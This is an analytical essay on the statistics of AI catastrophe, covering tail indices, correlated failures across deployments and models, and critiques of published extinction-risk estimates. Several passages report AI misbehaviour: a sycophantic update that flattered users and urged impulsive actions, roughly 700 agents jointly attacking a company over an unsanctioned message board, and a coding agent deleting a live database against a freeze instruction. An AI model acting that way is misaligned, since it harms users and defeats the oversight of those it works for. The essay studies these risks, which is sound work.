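Suppose that each of 1,000 sites has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure per year, that a failure kills at least ten people, and that α is 0.62. If there is no limit on the toll at one site, the yearly probability of a million deaths is about 1 in 1,300 for independent sites and 1 in 17,000 for fully dependent ones. If no site can kill more than 100,000 people, perhaps because that is the population it serves, a million deaths would take at least ten failures at or near the limit in the same year. That is practically impossible for independent sites. For fully dependent sites the probability is still 1 in 17,000, because 1,000 deaths at each site are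 enough. With this limit, independence is more dangerous for tolls below 100,000, but only correlated failures could realistically cause tolls well above that level.

A cap always makes the curves cross in this way because it makes the mean finite. Chen and colleagues show that independent losses with a finite mean cannot be worse than a single loss at every level. Chen and Wang describe a related result for insurers facing very heavy-tailed but capped losses: sharing a few such risks can leave an insurer worse off, but sharing enough of them leaves it better off. The number of sites and the cap on each therefore matter as much as α.

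The world's population limits the total death toll. But if one site could kill everybody, independence would remain more dangerous than full dependence all the way up to extinction, because any of the 1,000 sites could cause it. The full-dependence calculation also assumes that the sites kill different people. If a thousand laboratories all released a contagious virus, the epidemics would spread through the same population, so the total would be far less than a thousand times the toll of one. Correlation would then reduce the risk of the largest tolls even more than the multiplier suggests.

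The pandemic record can't determine whether α is above or below 1. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate has a rough 95% range of 0.4 to 1.7. Over that range, the multiplier for 1,000 fully dependent sites runs from 16 to 126,000, compared with 1,000 for independent sites. So even if the range applied to AI disasters, we would not know whether correlation makes extreme ones rarer or more common.

### A lump that small events do not reveal

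Analysts usually fit a tail to recorded events and extend it to larger ones. This works only if the same process produces both. A cause shared across deployments can add a separate group of very large events to the distribution, with few events of intermediate size.

Suppose the death tolls of ordinary AI failures follow a power law with an α of 1.6 above ten deaths, and one event in 1,000 comes from a common cause that kills a million people. The table gives the probability that an event reaches each toll.

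| Deaths | Ordinary failures only | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 38 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 610 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 980 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The two columns are nearly identical at 100 deaths but differ by a factor of 100,000 at a million. An analyst with 200 recorded events would have an 82% chance of seeing no common-cause event, and would then estimate an α close to 1.6 with no sign that anything was missing. From such a record, the analyst could rule out, at 95% confidence, only that common causes produce more than about 1.5% of events.

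Borrowing a heavier tail from pandemics would not solve the problem. With an α of 0.62, the estimated chance that an event kills a million people would be 1 in 1,300, which is close to the true figure. But this match is a coincidence, and it would disappear if the common cause were ten times rarer or killed half a million people instead. The same α would also overstate the chance of 1,000 deaths by a factor of about 35.

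Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, builds this kind of mixture for a warehouse where an AI-driven robot takes over the picking. With probability 1 − ε, the outcome comes from a distribution that engineers have already estimated for conventional machines, and with a small probability ε, from a heavy-tailed distribution of extreme failures. Perrier suggests that experts could choose ε by judgment and revise it as data arrive. This at least makes the assumption visible, but new data will change a small ε very slowly, so estimates for the largest disasters will depend on the experts' judgment for a long time.

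In the hospital example, the number of ordinary failures is weak evidence about whether a common cause exists. Hospitals that fail independently average 1 failure a year, while those with the common cause average 0.9 in nearly every year. Even an analyst who knew both rates in advance would need about 400 years of data to tell them apart reliably by counting failures. Information about why hospitals fail is more useful. If two fail in the same week because of the same update, that is direct evidence of a common cause, even if nobody dies. Measurements of how often real AI systems make the same mistakes are valuable for the same reason. However, there may be no such evidence of a common cause that has never struck, and people who expect AI either to stay under control or to kill everyone are imagining this situation.

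### Learning from safe operation

A company might argue that its AI system is safe because a million deployments have run without a disaster. How much this proves depends on the correlation between them. If N deployments have the same failure probability and any two have a correlation of ρ, their average failure rate is as precise as an estimate from

n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent deployments. Statisticians call n the effective sample size. As N grows, n approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

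| Deployments | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 10 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 999 | 100 | 10 |

With a correlation of 0.01 between deployments, a million deployments provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. The first thousand provide as much as 91 independent ones, so the other 999,000 add only about nine.

The effective sample size measures the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to what we can conclude from a record with no failures. If a million independent deployments run for a year without failing, the 95% upper limit on the yearly failure probability is about 3 in a million. If failures instead have a correlation of 0.01 between deployments, the limit depends on the source of the correlation. For example, if all the deployments share a failure rate that varies from year to year according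 to a beta distribution, a standard choice for an uncertain probability, a failure-free year for a million deployments provides about as much evidence as a failure-free year for 900 independent deployments. The limit then rises to about 3 in 1,000.

If a common cause would make every deployment fail at once, a year without such a failure counts as a single successful trial, whether a company has a thousand deployments or a million. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly probability is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 safe years under unchanged conditions. If the danger comes from updates, each update counts as a trial, so a company that releases one every week gets 52 trials a year. After a year without a disaster, it could rule out, with the same confidence, only a probability above about 6% per update.

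## How correlated are the failures of AI systems in practice?

AI models make the same mistakes much more often than they would if they failed independently. Models from different companies tend to choose the same wrong answers, and the programs they write tend to fail on the same inputs. Copies of one model share even more mistakes. But these measurements come from tests, and nobody has measured how often AI systems in use fail together in ways that kill people.

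In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) call this problem algorithmic monoculture, the tendency of models with shared components, such as the same training data, to fail on the same inputs.

### Wrong answers that different models share

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers hundreds of models and uses their answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measures how often they chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

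| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this overlap arises because certain wrong answers tempt people and models alike, so even two unrelated models would agree more often than random guessing predicts. The models' origins matter too. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the agreement rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

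Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates whom any good recruiter would reject, so the 20% is not all due to shared error. Still, the result shows that applying to many firms gives people little protection when the firms' models rank applicants similarly.

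AI models' forecasting errors are correlated too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for correlations between human forecasters' errors. The models may have seen some outcomes during training, but leaving out the 154 most suspect questions barely changed the average correlation.

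These correlations are less striking than they look. Spiro defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors under this definition, because the outcome is the same for both. The human range also comes from earlier research, so we don't know how correlated people's errors were on these 568 questions, and the real gap between models and people could be much smaller.

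A shared error does widespread harm only if people act on it. Spiro looked for signs that people were following AI models in 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus when ChatGPT appeared. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than expected if the forecasters were just moving towards the truth. The test was weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size Spiro estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and patients or junior staff might defer to a model more readily.

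Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, account for tempting wrong answers by using the other models' mistakes to estimate how much agreement to expect. To learn which pairs of models would share more errors than this estimate, they collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' responses compressed together, much as a zip program shrinks files with repeated patterns. They then removed the part of this measure that depended only on the responses' length and characters.

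Tieman and Markou found that pairs of AI systems whose responses differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The average correlation between structural difference and shared errors was a modest −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors after controlling for structural difference.

Tieman and Markou also used the measure to pick groups of five dissimilar models and had each group vote. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups whose models were individually just as accurate. Choosing the most dissimilar models removed only about one wrong answer in ten. Tieman and Markou suspect that the models differ little because companies use similar training data and methods.

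### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers worried about shared mistakes long before language models. One way to make critical software safer is to have several teams write the same program and use the output that most versions produce. This works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 programmers at two universities, who each wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

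In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used five coding agents running 23 models to write programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the original entrance test of 200 cases. They then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs, and 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if the programs failed independently.

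The overlap is clearest among the 21 programs that failed. In 121 of their 210 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different coding agents helped only a little. Exact matches made up 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% of pairs from different agents. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. The human programmers in 1986 had also made geometric mistakes, so part of the correlation comes from the task itself.

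Ron and colleagues then let every possible group of three programs vote. A group failed on an input if at least two of its members did.

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 48 | 17,296 |
| Never failed | 56% | 68% |
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Failures of the worst | 10,469 | 419 |

With voting, there are 131 failures, about a quarter fewer than the average of 173 for 47 of the 48 programs. The other program fails so often that including it in the average makes the reduction look like two-thirds.

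The 5,452 groups that failed on any input failed on an average of 416, and none failed on more than 419. Voting therefore removed nearly all the mistakes that one program made alone but left the inputs on which many programs failed together. Similarly, if a shared cause struck many hospitals at once, safeguards that work well against separate failures would barely reduce the death toll.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages, and the researchers discarded solutions that failed three basic tests. Having five programs vote raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. The table shows this share for groups of three programs,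 by what the programs had in common.

| Feature | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

The best pairing of models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible gain with five programs, but no combination was more reliable than the best model alone. Failures that looked different often had the same cause. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same reasoning error.

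These figures probably overstate how much the models have in common. The calculation treats every test as equally hard, so a test that most programs fail looks like evidence of correlation even if the programs have nothing else in common. Nogueira and colleagues partly address this by separating ordinary inputs from extreme ones, such as the largest value a program must handle. The share of pairs that overlapped significantly more than chance was 66% on ordinary inputs and 72% on extreme ones. The result for extreme inputs matters because disasters often begin in conditions that designers rarely test.

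It is unclear whether better models will share more mistakes or fewer. Kim and colleagues found more agreement among accurate models, and they cite a study by Goel and colleagues with a similar result. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. One explanation for their finding is that weak models make the same simple errors. For example, four models produced 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow on one problem, and the strongest models produced none. The studies also measure different things, since two models can fail the same question with different wrong answers. I wouldn't use either trend to predict how the most capable systems will behave.

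### Copies of one model

Most deployments of a commercial model run on the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, so an input that makes one copy fail will often make the others fail too. Randomness in a model's output makes the copies differ somewhat, but voting among several answers from the same model helps little, which suggests that the differences are small. Copies may also share central safeguards, so anyone who finds a way past them can use it against many customers.

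Updates are another shared cause of failure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the next day that the withdrawal was complete for free users but still under way for paying ones. The article puts the number of active users worldwide at 500 million.

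One change had altered the advice available to an enormous number of people within days. But the harm to each person would have depended on their state of mind and on whether they followed the advice. Failures of this kind are much less correlated in severity than in timing. Flattery is also much easier to notice than slightly wrong doses recommended by a medical model.

We can't estimate from this episode how often updates go wrong, because there had been far too few of them. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch.

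Copies can also misbehave by working together. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The numbers come from the evaluation group METR, whose staff worked at OpenAI for the group's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Tieman and Markou add that few of the agents involved refused to take part. The agents shared an origin and also communicated with each other, so a model that assumes only a shared fault or only contagion would miss part of the process.

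### How many deployments depend on one provider?

The more deployments depend on one company's models, the more widely a fault in those models can spread. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* states that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, and warns that a defect at any of them would spread to thousands of insured businesses. It takes the 80% figure from a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, but that report measures business spending on AI, which it puts at $37 billion for 2025, not deployments. A few heavy users can account for a large share of spending, while a hospital that runs a free model on its own computers may add almost nothing.

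Two sets of figures from 2025 give a similar total but disagree about which company leads.

| Provider | Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Langfuse, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25% | 55% |
| Anthropic | 32% | 7% |
| Google | 20% | 13% |
| All three | 77% | 76% |

TechBriefly (2025) reports that the Menlo figures come from a survey of 150 technical decision-makers and that Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic. According to heise online's *Changing of the guard*, the figures cover larger US companies and successful start-ups and exclude consumer products. Langfuse (2025), which sells software for monitoring AI applications, published its own data on model use, in which the three companies' combined share had fallen from 90% a year earlier.

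For a fault at one provider, that provider's share matters more than the combined share. If we treat the figures as shares of deployments, two randomly chosen deployments have the same provider at least 21% of the time in Menlo's data and 33% in Langfuse's. Even these percentages overstate the reach of a single fault, because each company offers several models and not every customer uses the newest. But different providers can have weaknesses in common, as the tests above show.

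None of these figures covers the deployments most likely to cause deaths. A provider with 10% of the whole market could supply most hospitals or most power companies, and its share of those sectors would affect a death toll far more than its overall share.

### What two software failures suggest about scale

Ordinary software gives some idea of how far a shared fault can spread. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The Guardian reported disruption to transportation, police and hospital systems in the United States. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff still had to fix many of the crashed computers by hand.

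The 8.5 million computers that failed were less than 1% of all Windows machines. Windows was far more common than CrowdStrike's product, so Windows' market share would have been a poor guide to how many computers would fail.

In October 2026, PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, needed emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Many people feared that attackers would exploit them on a massive scale. By 26 October, SC Media UK had reported successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but no mass exploitation.

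CrowdStrike's update caused the damage by itself, so computers failed soon after receiving it, whereas the flaw in PHP did nothing until an attacker used it, which gave website owners some time to install the fix. A faulty AI update could fail like CrowdStrike's, while a newly discovered way past a model's safeguards would be more like the PHP flaw. For a flaw that needs an attacker, the number of vulnerable deployments is only an upper limit on how many will fail.

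The number of failed machines is also a poor measure of deaths. When hospital computers fail, staff can often switch to paper or postpone treatment. An AI system that keeps running but gives dangerous advice may do more harm than one that stops, because nobody knows they need a fallback.

### What makes shared failures less likely

Using different models helps more than varying the prompt. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, mixing models raised the share of the possible gain from 27% to 44%, while mixing prompt styles raised it from 41% to 44%. A thousand hospitals that each write their own instructions for the same model would therefore probably still share most of its weaknesses. Giving the model different tools or sources of information might help more, but Nogueira and colleagues did not test that.

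Training several models separately protects against only some errors. Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors caused by chance events during training from errors caused by the data. If a model fails because of an unlucky training run, another run on the same data may succeed, so the probability that every model fails can drop quickly as models are added. But if the data contain no examples of some rare group, every model trained on that data may fail for that group.

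Suppose a data set is just large enough to contain, on average, one member of a group, such as patients with an unusual reaction to a drug. The chance that it contains none is about 37%, and reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data. Ten medical models trained on the same records would give those patients little more protection than one.

Buying the second model from another company is no guarantee of independence either. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists six things that two AI systems can have in common, including training data, an ancestor model, a vendor and a set of tools. Companies often train on the same public text, so changing vendor leaves much of the overlap in place. Ghanem's formula for one system checking another shows why this matters. Write b for the probability that the first system makes a dangerous error in a given situation, and t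 for the probability that the checker misses it. Averaged over all situations, the probability that an error gets through is

mean(b) × mean(t) + Cov(b, t)

The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when both systems tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose the first system makes an error in 1% of situations, and the checker would miss an error in 10% of situations. If their failures are unrelated, an error gets through in one of every 1,000 situations. But suppose a tenth of situations are hard, the first system makes all its errors there, and the checker would miss any error there but none elsewhere. The averages are still 1% and 10%, but an error now gets through in one of every 100 situations.

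Ghanem recommends checks that don't rely on a language model. A drug pump with a fixed maximum dose, for example, would block an overdose whatever its cause. The limit shares no training data with the AI system, so its failures should be much less correlated with the system's. But it covers only the dangers its designers thought of, and wouldn't stop a model from choosing the wrong drug at a permitted dose. A mistake in the limit would also affect every hospital that used the same pump, so local safeguards lower correlation most when they differ from site to site.

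Releasing an update in stages limits how many copies have the same fault at once, though the copies remain just as similar. Suppose an update harms one patient per hospital per month, and nobody connects the harm with the update for a month. If 1,000 hospitals install it immediately, it harms about 1,000 patients before anyone notices the connection. If ten hospitals try it for a month first, it harms about ten. But if the trial lasts only a week, the company will probably release the fault to everyone, and longer trials are hard to arrange for a company that updates its models every few weeks.

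Quick rollback helps when harm accumulates slowly. OpenAI could restore the older GPT-4o for everyone because it ran the model on its own servers. CrowdStrike acted much faster, but its update had done most of its damage by then. Rollback also depends on having something to restore. Ghanem describes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite an instruction to freeze all changes. A stored snapshot made recovery possible. Ghanem therefore proposes letting AI systems act quickly without approval only when people can reverse the action in time. Few decisions that could directly kill someone would meet that standard.

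### Shared wrong answers and shared deaths

No study measures how often deployed AI systems cause deaths together. The tests measure whether models fail on the same inputs, but a death toll also depends on whether such an input reaches many sites, when it reaches them and whether anyone intervenes.

If 1,000 hospitals used identical copies of a medical model that gives fatal advice for one patient in 100,000, the copies' failures on a test would be perfectly correlated, because every copy would fail on the same patients. If each hospital saw 100 patients a day, about one patient a day across all the hospitals would get fatal advice, usually at a different hospital each time. These deaths would belong to one event, but they would happen slowly enough for someone to notice a pattern and switch the model off. If a shortage instead forced every hospital to change to the same substitute drug on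 the same day, and the model's fault concerned that drug, hundreds of patients could die before anyone reacted, even though the correlation on the test would be the same.

For this reason, none of the measured figures can be used as the correlation between deployments. The 0.77 average for forecasting errors and the 60% agreement on wrong answers both come from different models answering the same questions. A correlation between hospitals would measure whether hospitals with different patients and staff fail in the same period.

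The tests may overstate the danger, because most wrong answers are harmless and doctors or engineers catch some of the others. But they also leave out shared updates, attackers who deliberately repeat a successful method, and agents that communicate with one another, so they may instead understate it. Nogueira and colleagues argue that their contest problems are a best case for independent failures, since real software has vaguer requirements and more shared parts.

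## Which AI risk estimates have borrowed a tail index, and do they hold up?

Hardly anyone has used a tail index from another kind of disaster to calculate an AI risk. The clearest attempt uses an index from wars, and its conclusion changes if you substitute the pandemic index. Other writers borrow only the general shape of a power law, or combine it with other evidence. Forecasters who don't mention an index still imply one when they give probabilities for disasters of two different sizes. All of these estimates depend more on assumptions about AI than on records of past deaths.

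### A 239% chance of catastrophe

Vasco Grilo, who extrapolated from the pandemic record to human extinction, did something similar with wars in an online exchange with Michael Dickens. Dickens had guessed offhand that there was a 30% chance of AI causing extinction and perhaps a 20% chance of superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) arriving within ten years. Grilo multiplied the two to get a 6% chance of extinction in that time.

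Grilo then applied a tail index of 1.60, the average for power laws that describe battle deaths per war. At that index, an event at least ten times as deadly is about 2.5% as likely (10^−1.60). Extinction would kill ten times as many people as the loss of a tenth of humanity, so a 6% chance of extinction implies a 239% chance (0.06 / 0.0251) that at least a tenth of humanity dies. Grilo called this impossibly high and suggested that Dickens's numbers did not fit the usual pattern of catastrophes. Grilo's own estimate of the chance of human extinction within ten years was below one in a million.

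Dickens accepted the arithmetic but not the power law. Dickens thought superintelligent AI would most likely kill either everyone or no one. An AI disaster that killed about a tenth of humanity, perhaps because a country had given an AI control of its nuclear weapons, seemed far less likely, at around one in a thousand. Dickens thought a power law might fit battle deaths, or deaths from many causes combined, but not deaths from AI.

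Grilo's calculation gives a different result with a tail index (α) from pandemics. When α is 0.62, an event ten times as deadly is 24% as likely, so a 6% chance of extinction requires only a 25% chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies. That is alarming but possible. The required chance exceeds 100% only when α is above 1.22.

The division gives the expected number of catastrophes in ten years, which can be more than one, so 239% is not strictly a contradiction. If catastrophes arrive independently, an expected number of about 2.4 means a 91% chance of at least one. The table gives both the expected number and the chance of at least one for a 6% chance of extinction.

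| α | Grilo's sum | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15% | 14% |
| 0.62 | 25% | 23% |
| 1 | 60% | 46% |
| 1.60 | 239% | 91% |

Cirillo and Taleb's rough range for the pandemic index, 0.4 to 1.7, includes the index in every row. We therefore can't use the pandemic record to determine whether Dickens's 6% is compatible with a power law, even if AI deaths followed the same one as pandemic deaths.

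Using 0.62 removes the impossible number but not the disagreement. At that index, about three in four catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity stop short of killing everyone, compared with only about one in sixty by Dickens's numbers. Dickens's figure corresponds to an α of less than 0.01, which puts nearly all of the tail's probability at extinction. Dickens has no data to support that view, and Grilo has no data showing that AI disasters grow as wars do.

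Grilo also conceded that a power law probably overstates the risk of extinction, because real tails tend to fall faster as the death toll approaches the whole population. A pure power law makes going from eight billion deaths to sixteen billion as likely as going from four billion to eight billion. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, he fits many types of distribution to conflict deaths instead of relying on the power law. A faster fall would make Dickens's 6% even harder to reconcile with the record of wars. It also means the power law is least reliable in the range where Grilo used it, from a tenth of humanity dying to everyone dying.

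### Extinction estimated from small disasters

Grilo also extrapolated in the opposite direction, from small disasters to extinction. He fitted a power law to Metaculus forecasts of small AI catastrophes, which gave a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction causes human extinction before 2100.

Dickens replied that other models would dominate Grilo's 0.004% estimate even for someone who was 99% sure of it. If the remaining 1% of the weight goes to a model that gives a 30% chance of extinction, Dickens's own figure, the combined estimate is about 0.3%. That is about 76 times Grilo's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the model with the 1% weight. Grilo's estimate would contribute more than the other model only if the other model's weight were less than 1 in 7,500.

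Dickens added that uncertainty about α should raise the estimate even if the power law is correct. Eight billion deaths is eight million times as many as 1,000, so if α is 1, one in eight million events that kill at least 1,000 people would kill at least eight billion. If α is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average is still 1, but the probability rises to about one in 5,700, almost all of it from the case where α is 0.5 and the tail is heavier.

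Both objections seem right to me, but the argument about rival models is easy to abuse. Anyone can propose a model with a high probability of doom, and even a small weight on it will dominate the overall estimate. The disagreement is then about how much weight the rival model deserves, and we can't work that out from a tail index.

The extrapolation is fragile, as Metaculus forecasts from about early 2025 show. Forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and a 25% chance of at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. If they were thinking of deaths, the larger event is ten times the size of the smaller and the tail index α is about 0.75. If they were thinking of money, it is 200 times the size and α is about 0.32. Extrapolating from 1,000 deaths to eight billion, at a constant yearly rate until 2100, gives a chance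 of extinction of about 0.002% with the first α and about 1.8% with the second. The lower estimate is close to Grilo's figure, and the higher one is roughly 800 times the lower.

Grilo's conclusions about AI have also varied with his method. In *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, Grilo (2022) combined other Metaculus forecasts with his own and another researcher's guesses. He found AI about as important, relative to other threats, as in the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which rank it very high.

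Lowering the tail index from 1.60 to 0.62, which makes the tail heavier, has opposite effects in Grilo's two calculations. It lowers the implied chance of a smaller catastrophe about tenfold when the calculation starts from extinction, but makes extinction almost six million times as likely when the calculation starts from a disaster with 1,000 deaths. Anyone who borrows an index therefore has to justify both its value and the direction of the calculation.

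### Plagues as a starting point

*The curve of AI death*, an essay by the creator of the Manifold question about ten million deaths, offers plagues as a prior for AI. A prior is a starting estimate made before considering the specific evidence. The worst new plagues are disproportionately worse than mid-sized ones, and the same is true of financial disasters and deaths in conflicts. The essay therefore recommends some sort of power law for AI deaths too, while allowing that the curve could be "spikier" than usual because events may move faster.

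Dickens holds a nearly binary view, in which a few people die in accidents and then everyone dies at once. The essay rejects this view because the arguments for it consist of thought experiments and vague terms, which seem too weak to move anyone so far from the prior.

This demand for evidence is reasonable, but the prior needs evidence too, because plagues spread by contagion and a shared fault in an AI model may not. The essay also gives no tail index (α). If α could take any value between 0.34 and 1.66, the chance that a disaster with 1,000 deaths would grow to a million could be anywhere from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 95,000. Because the curve can also be "spikier" by an unspecified amount, almost any record of AI deaths would fit it.

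The essay's practical proposal is better than its prior. Markets on human extinction work badly because nobody who bets on extinction can collect the winnings, so the essay suggests markets on smaller death tolls. Together, these would trace a curve for AI deaths, much as bond yields do for interest rates. They would measure the curve's slope directly, so forecasters would not have to take it from past pandemics.

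Prediction markets have so far been too thinly traded to provide a reliable tail index for AI disasters. In a Manifold series on AI disasters before 2029, traders in about early 2025 gave a 55% chance of at least 1,000 deaths and a 56% chance of at least 10,000. Any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so the second probability should not have been higher than the first. Most of the questions had fewer than fifteen traders.

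### Adding AI to a catalogue of catastrophes

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He found eleven events since 1500 that had each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about one every fifty years. Above that level, frequency was roughly proportional to 1/severity, which means the tail index, α, is about 1. Catastrophes that kill 10% of the population should then occur about once in 500 years, which gives a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years.

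Steinhardt estimated by judgment, not from this index, that AI would add another 10 percentage points over the 25 years. He compared AI to the causes of past catastrophes. Like a pathogen, an AI system can copy itself and adapt, and like an army, AI systems may coordinate and seek power. He also noted that many past technologies had not caused a catastrophe on this scale. Changing α would therefore not affect the AI part of his estimate, which is two-thirds of the total.

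The 5% is uncertain. With an α of 1, eleven events above the 1% level imply only about one above 10%, so the estimate relies on the most extreme events in the record. The slope is also shallower for smaller events. Steinhardt's frequencies for death shares of 0.1% and 1% are 0.08 and 0.02 a year, which gives an α of about 0.6 between them. He suggests that the true curve may be log-normal or that small events are missing from the lists. Corral encountered the same two explanations when analysing epidemics.

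The line also can't continue all the way to extinction. With an α of 1, an event that kills everyone would happen about once every 5,000 years. At that rate, it would be practically impossible for our species to have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. A slope that fits catastrophes killing 1% to 10% of people fairly well can therefore badly overstate the risk of extinction.

A catalogue can also miss whole categories. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, tried to list everything that might cause a global catastrophe. One of them remarked that the group still rated causes they had not thought of among the most probable.

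### Many reference classes at once

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* is the broadest attempt. It estimates the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans, using sources as different as animal extinctions, earlier inventions and car recalls. Its estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with an average of about 0.03% or 4%, depending on the averaging method.

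Freitas-Groff uses power laws in two places. One is a bioterrorism curve from earlier work by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which gives a 1 in 89,000 chance that an attack kills eight billion people. At one attack a year, that comes to 0.056% over fifty years, the highest figure among the known extinction threats. He raised the estimate by leaving out an adjustment that the original work had made by intuition. He uses the result as a benchmark for how easily anything could wipe out humanity, but suspects it is too low for AGI because AGI could pursue goals.

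The other use of power laws is more relevant here because it is based on deaths from AI itself. Freitas-Groff fitted several curves to the AI Incident Database and extended each to eight billion deaths. The table gives the resulting chance that a serious incident kills that many people.

| People counted | Power law | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Killed directly | 1 in 205 million | practically zero |
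| Killed directly or indirectly | 1 in 3 million | practically zero |
| Killed or repressed | 1 in 76,000 | 1 in 8 billion |

If each power law starts at one death, these chances correspond to an α of about 0.84, 0.65 and 0.49. The middle one is almost the same as the pandemic index. But none of the curves passes a goodness-of-fit test, and Freitas-Groff estimated that AI had killed people in a few dozen incidents at most, and more reasonably in fewer than ten. Also counting people who had suffered repression made the estimated chance of the worst outcome forty times as high. Because the index changes this much with the definition of a victim, we can't use it to confirm anything about pandemics.

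Freitas-Groff calls these extrapolations tenuous and gives them little weight. His averages depend mostly on what happened to other species when more intelligent ones appeared, including the large animals that died out after humans arrived. Those cases give a fifty-year extinction risk of 0.5% or 6.7%, again depending on the type of average. A commenter on *AGI catastrophe and takeover*, the forum version, proposed other human species as a closer comparison. Freitas-Groff thought *Homo sapiens* might have driven about one in eighteen of them to extinction, but found the evidence too unclear to include. His estimates would still hold without any of the study's power laws, so they neither support nor undermine the use of a pandemic index.

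### Is any reference class informative?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, would reject all of these estimates. They argue that human extinction through AI has no usable reference class, and that without a relevant record or a reliable model of the process, forecasters have only personal judgment, which varies enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, put it close to zero.

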